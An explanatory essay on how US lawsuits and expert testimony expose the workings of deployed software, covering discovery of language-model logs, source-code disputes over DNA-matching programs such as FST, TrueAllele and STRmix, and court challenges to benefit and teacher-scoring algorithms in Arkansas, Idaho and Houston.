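# How litigation and expert testimony expose the internal behaviour of deployed AI systems

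## How a lawsuit opens an AI system to inspection

During the discovery stage of a civil lawsuit in the United States, each side can compel the other to hand over documents, data and testimony relevant to the dispute. When the dispute concerns an artificial intelligence (AI) system, discovery can include the system's code, training data and logs, as well as its developers' emails. Each side can also hire expert witnesses, who may give opinions as well as report facts, to examine this material and explain it under oath. Newspapers have used these powers against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and crash victims' families have used them against Tesla. Defendants in criminal cases have sought similar access to the software that matched their DNA.

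### The layers of an AI system

Without a lawsuit, outsiders mostly have to rely on a system's outputs. Anyone can type a question into a chatbot and keep the answer, but the computation usually runs on the company's machines, and the company decides what else to publish. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies the kinds of access an outside examiner might have. With black-box access, the examiner chooses inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a model uses to choose its words. White-box access includes the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs. It lets the examiner follow the intermediate calculations or retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, namely source code (a program's human-readable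 instructions), training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. Logs, the records a deployed system keeps of its inputs, outputs and internal events, are also very important in a lawsuit, because a court often has to decide what a system did on a particular day.

Researchers disagree about how much an examiner can learn from an AI system's outputs alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit because examiners can easily repeat their queries and the results show how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues answer that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so the examiner's choice of questions shapes the result. The examiner also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the test can correct the answers on it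 without fixing the underlying fault.

The company may also have changed the system since the events in dispute, so testing the current version may reveal little about the version that caused the harm. In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the scientific manual for US federal judges, Baker and Hobart (2025) warn that constant revision makes it hard to assess a tool as it stood when a doctor relied on it or a car crashed.

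A system's internal behaviour here means what it computed, recorded or had learned, together with what its makers knew about it. The makers' knowledge is not strictly the machine's behaviour, but it is included because liability often depends on it. For example, a company that had seen a fault in its own tests is in a different legal position from one that had not.

### How a language model produces an answer

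Many of the recent cases concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Such a model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts each next token in large amounts of text, and after each round of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers turns this text predictor into an assistant. To answer a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the pick is a weighted random draw, controlled by a setting called temperature. Above zero, the software sometimes picks less probable tokens, and one different token early on can change the rest of the answer. At zero,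 it should always pick the most probable token, yet answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which a model received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers differed because the load on the server changed. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can produce slightly different sums. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

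These small numerical differences matter most when no single token is much more probable than the others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them across several chips and models, and found a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. An expert who repeats a plaintiff's prompt and gets a harmless answer has therefore not shown that the plaintiff invented the harmful one. A single harmful answer also does not establish how often the system gives it.

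### From the complaint to the expert's report

Suppose an online pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take three times the safe dose of paracetamol, and she does so and suffers liver damage. She sues the company that developed the chatbot in a US federal court. Her lawyers begin with a complaint, a public document alleging what the company did and which laws it broke. At this point they can draw only on her screenshots, her medical records and whatever the company has published. If the company asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge assumes that her factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. A refusal to dismiss the case therefore doesn't establish what the chatbot did.

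By then the company is under a preservation duty, which requires it to keep evidence once a lawsuit is under way or expected. This can be burdensome for AI developers, which routinely delete logs and replace models. The company in the example would have to keep the record of her conversation and, if it still had them, the version of the model that answered her and its settings. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26, as reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 26*, requires the parties to address how electronic information will be preserved in their discovery plan. Losing or destroying evidence that a party had a duty to keep is called spoliation. If the company lost the data because it failed to take reasonable steps, and the data cannot be recovered from another source, the judge can order measures to repair the damage to her case. If the company also meant to deprive her of the data, the judge can tell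 the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to the company. Preservation determines what will be available to inspect, though it does not by itself give outsiders access. In litigation over Tesla's Autopilot, a central dispute was whether a car's own record of a crash had survived.

Discovery begins with an automatic exchange. Under the rules in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, each party must name the people, and provide or describe the documents and data, that it may use to support its own side. The company therefore need not volunteer material that would hurt its case, so the customer's lawyers have to ask for it. They can request the logs, the company's hidden instructions to the chatbot, its tests of dosage questions and complaints from other users. They can also ask to inspect, copy, test or sample electronic data. The company can object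 that a request is irrelevant or out of proportion to the case. The New York Times and OpenAI had this kind of dispute over 20 million chat logs.

Baker and Hobart expect frequent disputes over how deep such requests may go. Their example is a malpractice suit over a doctor's use of an AI tool that reads medical images. The patient's expert could argue that only the training and test data would show whether the developer had trained the tool to detect the patient's disease, using data from comparable patients.

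Companies also object that code and weights are trade secrets. Baker and Hobart are sceptical of litigants who refuse for this reason to show them even to the court, because a judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see material produced in discovery and what they may do with it. For source code, the other side's expert often reads it in a lawyer's office, on a computer without an internet connection, and may not copy it. More of the system is usually visible at this stage than at any other in the case, but only to very few people. The customer's lawyers and their approved experts may read the code, but the customer herself may not.

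Her lawyers can then take depositions, in which they question witnesses under oath before trial. They can require the company to send a representative to answer for it, and they can ask individual engineers when they first learned that the system was giving dangerous answers about dosage. The transcripts go to the parties. Each side's experts write reports, which must contain all the opinions they will give and the facts or data they considered in forming them. The opposing experts reply, and the lawyers question the experts too.

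The public usually learns of this material only when a party files it with the court, such as in an attachment to a motion. Even then, the judge may allow the document to be sealed, which keeps it out of the public record. Sealing applies to the court's own file and is separate from the protective order, which covers what the parties exchange. The rules for sealing are under review by the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2025), which drafts changes to federal civil procedure and had filing under seal on its agenda in October 2025.

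Under federal criminal rules, the government must let defendants inspect documents and data in its possession that are material to preparing the defence. Baker and Hobart expect disputes over whether this covers the mathematics, training data and validation of a tool such as face recognition, since any of these might cast doubt on a match. If a private vendor holds the code, the defendant may also need a court order against the vendor.

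### The judge as gatekeeper

A federal judge may still exclude the testimony of an expert who has inspected the system. If the other side objects, the judge must apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence before the jury can hear the expert. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) requires that the witness be qualified and that the party offering the testimony show it is more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

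The customer's expert might put 500 dosage questions to the preserved chatbot and judge 4 per cent of the answers dangerous. The company's lawyers might accept that the figure would help a jury. They could still challenge the facts by asking whether the 500 questions resembled those that real customers ask, and the method by asking who decided which answers were dangerous and whether the expert repeated each question often enough to allow for random variation. The expert's application of the method would fail if the test left out the company's hidden instructions or used a different temperature from the deployed chatbot's. Even a sound test would not allow the expert to tell the jury that the chatbot gave this customer a dangerous answer, because the customer would need the log or her screenshot to show that.

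The last point reflects an amendment of December 2023, which stresses that an opinion must stay within what the method can support. The amendment also corrected many judges' practice of leaving the jury to weigh doubts about an expert's factual basis or application of a method. The committee notes in the U.S. Code call this an incorrect application of the rule. The drafting committee worked on the change for six years, according to its reporter, Daniel Capra, in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). The rule still does not require an expert's opinion to be correct. A court can admit two experts who contradict each other, so admitting an expert's opinion does not endorse it.

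An older test asked less of the judge. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists, and some states still apply that standard. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993) ended its reign in federal courts. The plaintiffs claimed that the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. The trial judge had excluded their expert evidence under *Frye* and granted summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no material fact is in real dispute. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance could not be the only test and made the judge a gatekeeper, who must assess reliability directly. It offered five flexible factors:

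- whether anyone can test the technique, or has done so
- peer review and publication
- the known or potential rate of error
- standards that control how experts use the technique
- general acceptance in the field

The plaintiffs lost again when the case went back to the appeals court. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), the court objected that the plaintiffs' experts had done their research solely for the litigation, had not submitted it to peer review and had not explained their methods. Without admissible evidence that the drug caused the injuries, the plaintiffs had no case to put to a jury. Experts on commercial AI systems could face the same objection, since they often first see inside the system through the lawsuit. The court did allow experts without independent research to show that their method is sound by pointing to objective sources,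 such as published work.

Peer review is harder to supply. Baker and Hobart doubt that a credible review is possible without the algorithm, its weights and its data. In their example, Stanford researchers built a program that read chest X-rays better than doctors. Outside reviewers discovered that it raised its score for disease when the image came from a portable machine, which hospitals use more often for patients who are already ill. A proposed Rule 707 would extend the tests of Rule 702 to some machine output that a party offers without an expert.

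### Experts in English and German courts

English judges control experts more tightly from the start. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, the section of the civil procedure rules on experts, no party may call an expert without the court's permission, and the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the party who pays. The judge can order the parties to share a single joint expert. If each side has its own, the judge can direct the experts to confer and write a statement of where they agree and disagree, and why. The court may also order a party to write down and hand over information that is not reasonably available to the other side, a provision that suits AI disputes particularly well.

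In Germany the court normally selects the expert and frames the questions. A party may commission its own report, but the court treats it as part of that party's argument. Germany also has no general American-style discovery, although a judge can order a party to produce particular documents. A German claimant is therefore more likely than an American one to have to build the case from the system's outputs, without a broad search of the developer's files.

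### Allegations, opinions, findings and settlements

The complaint in the pharmacy case alleges that the filter that should have blocked the answer was switched off. The customer's lawyers may have had little more than an inference to support this. Once her expert has read the code and the logs and repeats the statement in a report, it is an expert opinion, with reasons that the company's expert can attack. It becomes a finding only if a judge or jury decides that it is true. A jury's verdict may not go into that much detail. Jurors often answer a few broad questions, such as whether the product was defective and what the company should pay, without saying which part of the expert's account persuaded them.

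Many cases never get that far. If the judge grants summary judgment, there is no trial, and the ruling may rest on a legal point that doesn't depend on whether the filter was on. At a trial, the public can see the witnesses and exhibits, although the judge can close the courtroom to protect trade secrets. A settlement ends the case without a finding on the filter, usually without any admission by the company and often on confidential terms. The protective order normally stays in force, so the expert who read the code must return or destroy the material and may not describe it to anyone else.

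## DNA-matching software: reading the source code

Criminal defendants in the United States were demanding the source code of forensic software long before anyone sued over a chatbot. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court made the manufacturer of a breathalyser disclose its code, and outside reviewers found significant errors. Later disputes have concerned programs that assess whether a suspect's DNA is part of a mixture. A breathalyser takes a measurement that a blood test can check, whereas these programs apply statistical rules written by their developers to infer from incomplete data who might have left a sample. An expert with the code can read those rules, and a laboratory can test the program on mixtures from known contributors. Courts have had to decide whether such testing makes reading the code unnecessary.

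### What the software computes

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at a set of locations, or loci, where people tend to differ. At each one a person has two variants, called alleles, one from each parent. With a clean sample from one person, an analyst can simply compare two lists of variants. If several people have handled a gun, their variants overlap, and the analyst may not know how many people there were. With very little DNA, the laboratory process can also miss a variant that is present (drop-out) or detect a stray one from contamination (drop-in). Probabilistic genotyping software models these effects and calculates a likelihood ratio:

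LR = P(evidence | suspect contributed) / P(evidence | suspect did not contribute)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The program calculates a ratio for each location and multiplies them, assuming the locations are independent. Suppose four locations give ratios of 20, 6, 0.1 and 5. The combined ratio is 60. The third location favours the suspect, because the evidence there is ten times more probable if he did not contribute. If the program drops that location without reporting it, the combined ratio rises to 600. New York City's laboratory would describe 60 as "moderate" support for the prosecution's hypothesis and 600 as "strong". Dropping the first location instead would reduce the combined ratio to 3, or "limited" support.

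The odds that the suspect contributed depend on the other evidence as well as the likelihood ratio. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 before the DNA test, a ratio of 60 raises them to 60 to 1,000, a probability of about 6 per cent. The same ratio would make the suspect 60 times more likely than not to have contributed only if the odds were even before the test.

### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

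New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and began using it on criminal cases in 2011. The laboratory estimated that it used FST in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years. When defence lawyers asked for the code, the laboratory refused, saying it was proprietary.

The refusal ended with *United States v. Kevin Johnson*, a federal gun-possession case. Police found two guns in the Bronx apartment where Johnson was staying with a former girlfriend. FST produced a likelihood ratio of 156 for the DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* (2017). In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the code was relevant at least to a hearing on whether to admit the expert evidence, as the ABA Journal's *Federal judge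 releases DNA software source code* reports. She was the first judge to make the laboratory give the code to the defence. Her protective order barred the lawyers and experts from discussing what they saw.

Nathaniel Adams, the defence expert and an engineer at a private forensics company in Ohio, found a routine called CheckFrequencyForRemoval. At each location, it added up the frequencies of the variants detected in the sample, separately for each of four reference populations. If the total reached 97 per cent in any population, the routine removed the location from the calculation. FST did not notify users when this happened. Such a location can hardly incriminate anyone, because almost everybody's variants are in the sample, but it can help a suspect who has a rare variant that is missing from it. Adams wrote in his affidavit that the correctness of the program's behaviour "should be seriously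 questioned".

Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory, later said in an affidavit that soon after the laboratory started using FST on cases, he and his colleagues discovered a mathematical problem that could skew results. They took the program offline, rewrote parts of it and ran what he called a performance check before using it on cases again. They did not repeat the full validation study, in which the laboratory had tested FST on known mixtures, or tell the state commission that had approved the program. Lien's reason was that the change did not affect its methodology. Defence lawyers suspected that this rewrite had introduced the deletion routine. The laboratory dismissed Adams's criticisms as cosmetic and maintained that FST's calculations were reliable.

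In September 2017 ProPublica, a news organisation, asked Caproni to lift the protective order because of the public interest in the code. The laboratory did not oppose the request, though its general counsel told the judge it would continue to defend FST. Caproni lifted the order in October, and ProPublica put the code online. Her two orders decided who could see the code and made no finding that FST was unreliable. Almost every judge who had considered FST results had admitted them, but Mark Dwyer, a state judge, had excluded them in two cases in 2014 and excluded them in two more in the week of Caproni's ruling. By then the laboratory had replaced FST with a newer program.

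Publication let researchers measure the routine's effect. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran FST with the routine on and off. The team included Adams and two defence lawyers, so it was not neutral, but it used 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. The routine deleted at least one location in 104 of them. The researchers then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them. They concluded that the routine skewed non-contributors' ratios towards inclusion, and found that in five of the 28,000 comparisons it turned a correct result into one that wrongly implicated someone.

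The effect looks smaller in Matthews and colleagues' own table, which shows 23 false inclusions with the routine on and 23 with it off, because about as many errors disappeared as appeared. None of the new false inclusions had more than "moderate" support. The routine also sometimes hurt the prosecution. It changed three true contributors from included to excluded, and one from excluded to included. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the laboratory had deliberately tried to disadvantage defendants. They traced the routine to a crude fix for frequencies that sometimes added up to more than 100 per cent at a location, which is impossible. The laboratory deleted locations near that limit instead of fixing the cause.

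### TrueAllele and the trade-secret objection

TrueAllele belongs to a private company, Cybergenetics, which has fought harder to keep its code secret than the public laboratory that owned New York's program. The leading decision is *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), by the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court. Police arrested Pickett and another man after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. They found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's escape route. Conventional analysis linked him to the mask but could not handle the sample from the revolver. TrueAllele identified him as a source of the DNA on the revolver.

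Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for the prosecution at a hearing on whether the method met New Jersey's *Frye* test of general acceptance. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the code and the records of how the company had developed and tested it. Perlin objected that the code was a trade secret in a market with at least ten rival groups. He also argued that the defence did not need it, because more than thirty validation studies and publications supported the program and the company let defendants test it online. The code ran to about 170,000 lines, and he estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish.

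The company offered an inspection on strict terms. Its representative would supervise the defence expert under video surveillance, and the expert could take only handwritten notes and would automatically owe $1 million for any breach. Adams, whom the defence had hired in this case too, replied that he needed to compile and run the code to inspect it rigorously. The company dropped some conditions but kept the handwriting rule and the liability. The trial judge sided with the prosecution in 2020.

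The appeal judges reversed that decision. They accepted that the code was a trade secret but held that a protective order could keep it from competitors, as such orders routinely do in civil cases. They noted that a federal court in California that hears some of the country's most valuable patent disputes uses a model order with no automatic financial penalty. Perlin's estimate of eight and a half years also worked against him, because it suggested that inspecting the code by eye, with pen and paper, would achieve very little.

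The court counted 36 validation studies by Cybergenetics, police laboratories or both. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the other. None of the 36 examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Eighteen other courts had refused access to the code, but the New Jersey judges called those rulings a "house of cards" because many relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, which cited two studies without mentioning that Perlin had worked on both.

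A defendant in New Jersey must still show a particular need for the code. The trial judge considers whether there is a rational basis for the request, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and anything unusual about the case. Pickett met that test, and the court ordered disclosure of the code, design documents, bug reports and change logs. It said that errors in other programs did not prove that TrueAllele had any.

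According to Cybergenetics, the prosecution objected that the court had disregarded rulings elsewhere that followed hearings with live testimony, while Pickett's case had no such hearing on the code. *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (The Markup, 2021) reports that soon afterwards, defence teams in two other TrueAllele cases moved from viewing the code with pen and paper to an electronic copy they could run. Other judges have continued to admit TrueAllele's results. In a 2023 federal gun case in Pennsylvania, Chief Judge Matthew Brann found its methodology sufficiently reliable under *Daubert*.

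### How the faults in STRmix came to light

The New Jersey court also relied on the history of STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, and got part of it wrong. The judges wrote that independent analysts discovered errors after a court forced the company to reveal its code, and that STRmix had produced false results in 60 cases in Queensland, Australia. Later in the opinion, they concede that testing had first detected the errors.

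The developers responded within two weeks. STRmix (2021) lists 14 faults in released versions and states that code review found none of them. Users or developers noticed three because of odd results in ordinary use, and found the other eleven by calculating intermediate steps separately and comparing the answers. The Queensland laboratory had amended 24 witness statements, all before the cases reached court, and in some of them the ratio did not change. This is the developers' own account, though they published technical details that others can check.

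An earlier statement, STRmix (2016), explains the Queensland fault. It could occur in mixtures of three or four people when the analyst assumed that a known person, such as a victim, had contributed and an unknown contributor could have had the same profile as that person. This tended to happen if the analyst had overestimated the number of contributors. South Australia's laboratory found 15 affected calculations out of about 17,000, and correcting them moved every result in the defendant's favour. The largest correction reduced a ratio of about 13 million to about 500,000, which would still be very strong evidence. Another ratio fell from 2, which is weak support, to 1, which is no support.

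By May 2024 STRmix's developers had counted fifteen faults in the program. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* includes one in the random-number generator, which the program uses to sample possible combinations of DNA profiles. The program set the generator's starting value by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and 1 a.m. the hour is zero, so every analysis begun then started from the same value. Another fault appeared when a count exceeded 2,147,483,647, the largest number the program could store there. The developers had fixed this fault in one series of versions, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient. In rare cases it could produce a ratio below 1 for someone who had contributed DNA to the sample.

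A careful reader could have found the midnight fault in a single line of code, whereas testing during office hours would never have triggered it. But reading code can also miss faults. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* reports that one independent analyst inspected the STRmix code three times and never identified a fault that affected the accuracy of its output. The developers have since acknowledged that some faults were present during those inspections.

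### Does validation make code review unnecessary?

The STRmix developers argue that testing is a better way to find errors than reading the code. Taylor, Bright and Buckleton (2017), in *A “Source” of Error*, say that subtle errors are nearly impossible to find by looking at code. In their experience, programmers first notice a discrepancy between the program's output and a known answer, then use it to work out which lines to examine. They also call an error arguably minor if it changes a ratio by less than the ordinary variation between runs. They nevertheless support giving defence experts confidential access to the code.

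FST shows the weakness of relying on validation alone, because the laboratory validated one version and then used another on cases. The laboratory had both versions and might have discovered the changed ratios by repeating the study after the rewrite. Defence experts had neither version and no reason to suspect that the program was deleting data. In *Pickett*, Upturn, a group that campaigns on technology and justice, likewise pointed out that the version of TrueAllele that analysed the evidence was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited.

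The New Jersey court objected on more theoretical grounds. Unlike a breathalyser reading, a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against, because it depends on the model's assumptions. The judges therefore considered reading the code the closest substitute for such a check. But testing can do more than this reasoning suggests. If a program's ratios are sound, no more than about one in 1,000 randomly chosen non-contributors should receive a ratio of 1,000 or more, and a laboratory can check this with known samples. Very large ratios are much harder to check this way. Testing the figure of 66 million in Johnson's case would take tens of millions of comparisons.

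Comparing two independently written programs is another check. EuroForMix is open-source, so anyone can read its code. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review published in April 2026, reports that EuroForMix's ratios for single-person samples matched those of STRmix to four significant figures. For mixtures, the two programs generally agreed to within a factor of ten. This agreement is reassuring about the overall approach, but such a comparison could have missed the Queensland fault, which usually changed ratios by a factor of about ten or less.

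Even sound software can give a misleading answer to a badly chosen question. In March 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn excluded DNA-mixture evidence in a case where six relatives had used the same comforter. According to *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a brief by Hausman, Pollock and colleagues supporting the defendant, the judge found gaps in what the laboratory was able to test and faulted the government for not giving the laboratory necessary facts. Reading the source code would not have solved either problem. The government appealed. Prosecutors elsewhere continue to cite courts' record of admitting such evidence. In a January 2025 brief in *State v. Caneiro*, the State of New Jersey (2025) argued that hearings across the country had shown STRmix to be reliable.

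The evidence supports using both code review and testing. Adams found a rule that nobody outside the laboratory knew to test for, but experiments on known mixtures were needed to show how much it mattered. Code review is good at finding undocumented rules and departures from a program's published method, but poor at showing how often a fault affects a result, or by how much. An expert who can run and change the code can investigate both the faults and their effects, so the dispute over pen and paper in *Pickett* concerned what an expert could find out, not just convenience.

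### Programs that learn their rules

Adams could find the deletion rule because a programmer had typed the figure 0.97 into the code. A large language model has no comparable line of code for most of what it does. Its code describes how to multiply and add the weights, and the same code with different weights would give different answers. Someone reading it could still find the parts that people wrote, such as a filter that blocks certain replies, the temperature setting or the rules for keeping logs, and these can be decisive in a lawsuit. But the code would not show why the model recommended a dangerous dose of a drug. To find that out, an expert would have to experiment on the model and perhaps examine its training data.

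DNA software already has a mild form of this problem. Its results depend on numbers estimated from data, such as how common each variant is in a population and how often drop-out occurs, and an expert who checks only the program's logic could miss a mistake in them. Matthews and colleagues recommend that developers disclose these numbers instead of leaving some of them hidden in the code. They could also measure the deletion routine's effect by switching it off and running the program again. That is much harder with a behaviour that depends on billions of weights, most of which also affect the model's other behaviours.

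## Scoring systems in schools, disability care and hiring

Public agencies and employers also use software to score people, for example to set a disabled person's hours of home care or to decide which job applicants a recruiter sees first. Unlike the researchers who eventually ran New York's DNA software, few people who challenged these scores in court could run the program that produced them. Their lawyers instead questioned the officials who relied on it, examined the data behind it, or hired experts to recompute the scores or compare results for different groups. The cases from Arkansas, Idaho and Houston date from the 2010s. In December 2026 the court hearing a case against the software company Workday had still not ruled on whether applicants can sue as a group.

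### Arkansas: questioning officials about home-care hours

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to set how many hours of home help Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, would pay for. Severely disabled people commonly received up to 56 hours a week, according to a case summary by the legal database Midpage. In January 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm that used an assessment to sort each person into a tier with a fixed number of hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials had approved its new care programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool.

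Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, sued in federal court after the department reduced their care, according to a 2016 account by their judge, Marshall. In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others filed a second case in state court. They alleged that the algorithm had cut their care hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours a week to about 32.

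Craig Cloud, the official in charge of the programme, and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the 16-page algorithm. This is according to *ARChoices*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the plaintiffs. About 100 people had asked Legal Aid for help in the past year, and most of them had been getting at least 40 hours of care a week before losing between 20 and 60 per cent. People whose hours rose had little reason to call a lawyer, so these figures cannot show the average effect. According to Legal Aid, the department had provided no data on whose hours had risen and whose had fallen.

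Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that two mistakes had also been found in the software. The vendor had installed a version that left out problems related to diabetes, and an error in the coding of cerebral palsy had produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly reducing their hours. Officials who do not understand an algorithm cannot be expected to notice such mistakes, and neither can patients who see only the final number of hours.

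In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted rules for doing so. His reason, according to Arkansas Online's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018), was that the department had not given the public adequate notice of the change. That did not require him to decide whether the algorithm assessed people's needs correctly.

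The department obtained an emergency rule within days and kept using the algorithm. Griffen held the department in contempt, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that order in 2019. Restoring the old system would not have been easy anyway. In an email quoted by Arkansas Online, a federal Medicaid official ruled out letting nurses allocate the hours at their discretion.

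### Idaho: examining the data behind a budget

In Idaho, the plaintiffs learned much more about how the state had built its tool. The state gave each adult with a developmental disability an annual budget for care at home or in the community. Assessors recorded the person's needs, and software used them to calculate the budget. For one plaintiff, K.C., the software started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

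In July 2011 the state changed the constant, the variables and their weights in its budget formula, and many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount without explaining the reduction, according to Midpage. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers in ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state called the reasons for the cuts trade secrets and refused to disclose the formula. The district judge temporarily restored the old budgets and ordered the state to provide documents behind the calculations, and a federal appeals court upheld his order in 2015.

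The plaintiffs' lawyers could then question Derrick Snow, the state's principal research analyst, about the records used to build the tool. His answers appear in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The state had started with 3,512 participants' records from 2009 and 2010 and immediately discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Of those that remained, 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million. Staff loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733. Nobody at the time investigated why the rest were unusable. A later analysis found that they lacked essential assessment data.

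The court said 66 per cent of the original sample went unused. That figure is correct only as a share of the roughly 2,200 records left after the first cut. Of all 3,512 records, 79 per cent went unused.

The state replied that the remaining sample of 733 records was still statistically significant. A sample that size can be large enough if the missing records resemble the remaining ones, but Snow himself had found that they did not entirely match. One region had far fewer records than its size warranted, probably because its record-keeping had changed. The judge added that so many known errors were a sign of substantial unknown ones and of poor quality control.

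The state's managers estimated that the tool would give inadequate budgets to between 10 and 15 per cent of participants, which meant hundreds of people. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the authorised budget, but this does not help participants whose budgets are too small. Staff could review the calculated budgets until the state abolished the process, and 62 per cent of budgets rose after such a review. This percentage probably overstates the tool's error rate, because people who considered their budgets too low had the most reason to seek a review. It still shows that staff often disagreed with the calculation when they looked at individual cases.

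The state had never checked how many people received too little. It knew that the tool needed recalculating every year but had not recalculated it. A manager testified that the state had planned regular tests, but had received legal advice to stop testing and improving the tool during the lawsuit.

Errors could also enter before the software ran. Assessors scored a person's abilities in a booklet, then copied the scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets. A difference of a few points could change the person's budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but could not copy its questions and answers or use it in an appeal hearing, because the publisher feared losing sales if copies circulated. The judge held that this ban violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. He suggested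 a protective order to address the publisher's concern.

He also found that the tool violated due process because it was unreliable enough to deprive people of their benefits arbitrarily. Snow and the plaintiffs' expert disagreed about how to repair it. The judge left that dispute open because he could not settle contested facts on summary judgment. He ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. A later settlement included a written standard for increasing a budget, clearer notices and a right for participants to copy their scoring booklets, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

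### Houston: scores that an expert could not recompute

Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved. It paid the software company SAS to calculate the scores with a system called EVAAS, which compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average. The system divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the resulting index to sort teachers into five bands. A teacher whose pupils fell 3 points short of the average, with a standard error of 1.5, would have an index of −2 and a rating of "below" average. If the standard error were 1.49, the index would be −2.01 and the rating "well below".

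According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the district in 2012 made low scores a ground for not renewing teachers' contracts, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The district reported that 20 to 25 per cent of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014.

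SAS treated its source code and method as trade secrets and would not disclose them even to the district. The district admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert, the economist Jesse Rothstein, had far more access to the underlying code than a teacher would, but could not reproduce the scores. The district had its own experts, Tom Kane and John Friedman, according to the education historian Ravitch (2017), but the judge noted that nobody had rebutted Rothstein's testimony that checking a score was impossible without SAS's equations, code, decision rules and assumptions.

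Rothstein's failure to reproduce the scores supported the teachers' claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. A public employer in Texas that wants to dismiss a teacher with a protected contract must explain its reasons in enough detail for her to show any error. She cannot do that if neither she nor an expert with much better access can check the score, even if the score is correct. Rothstein's result would have been little help in proving that a particular teacher deserved a higher rating, because an expert can fail to reproduce a correct score when a file is missing or the company uses an unpublished rule for pupils who change schools.

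The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers the government had fired after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. An appeals court ruled for the controllers because the laboratory had destroyed the samples and they could not arrange their own tests, although they had been able to question the laboratory's director about its methods. The court did not have to find that the original tests were wrong. Smith thought the teachers' position was stronger in one respect, because a drug test detects a physical substance by an accepted method, while experts disagreed about whether EVAAS measured good teaching.

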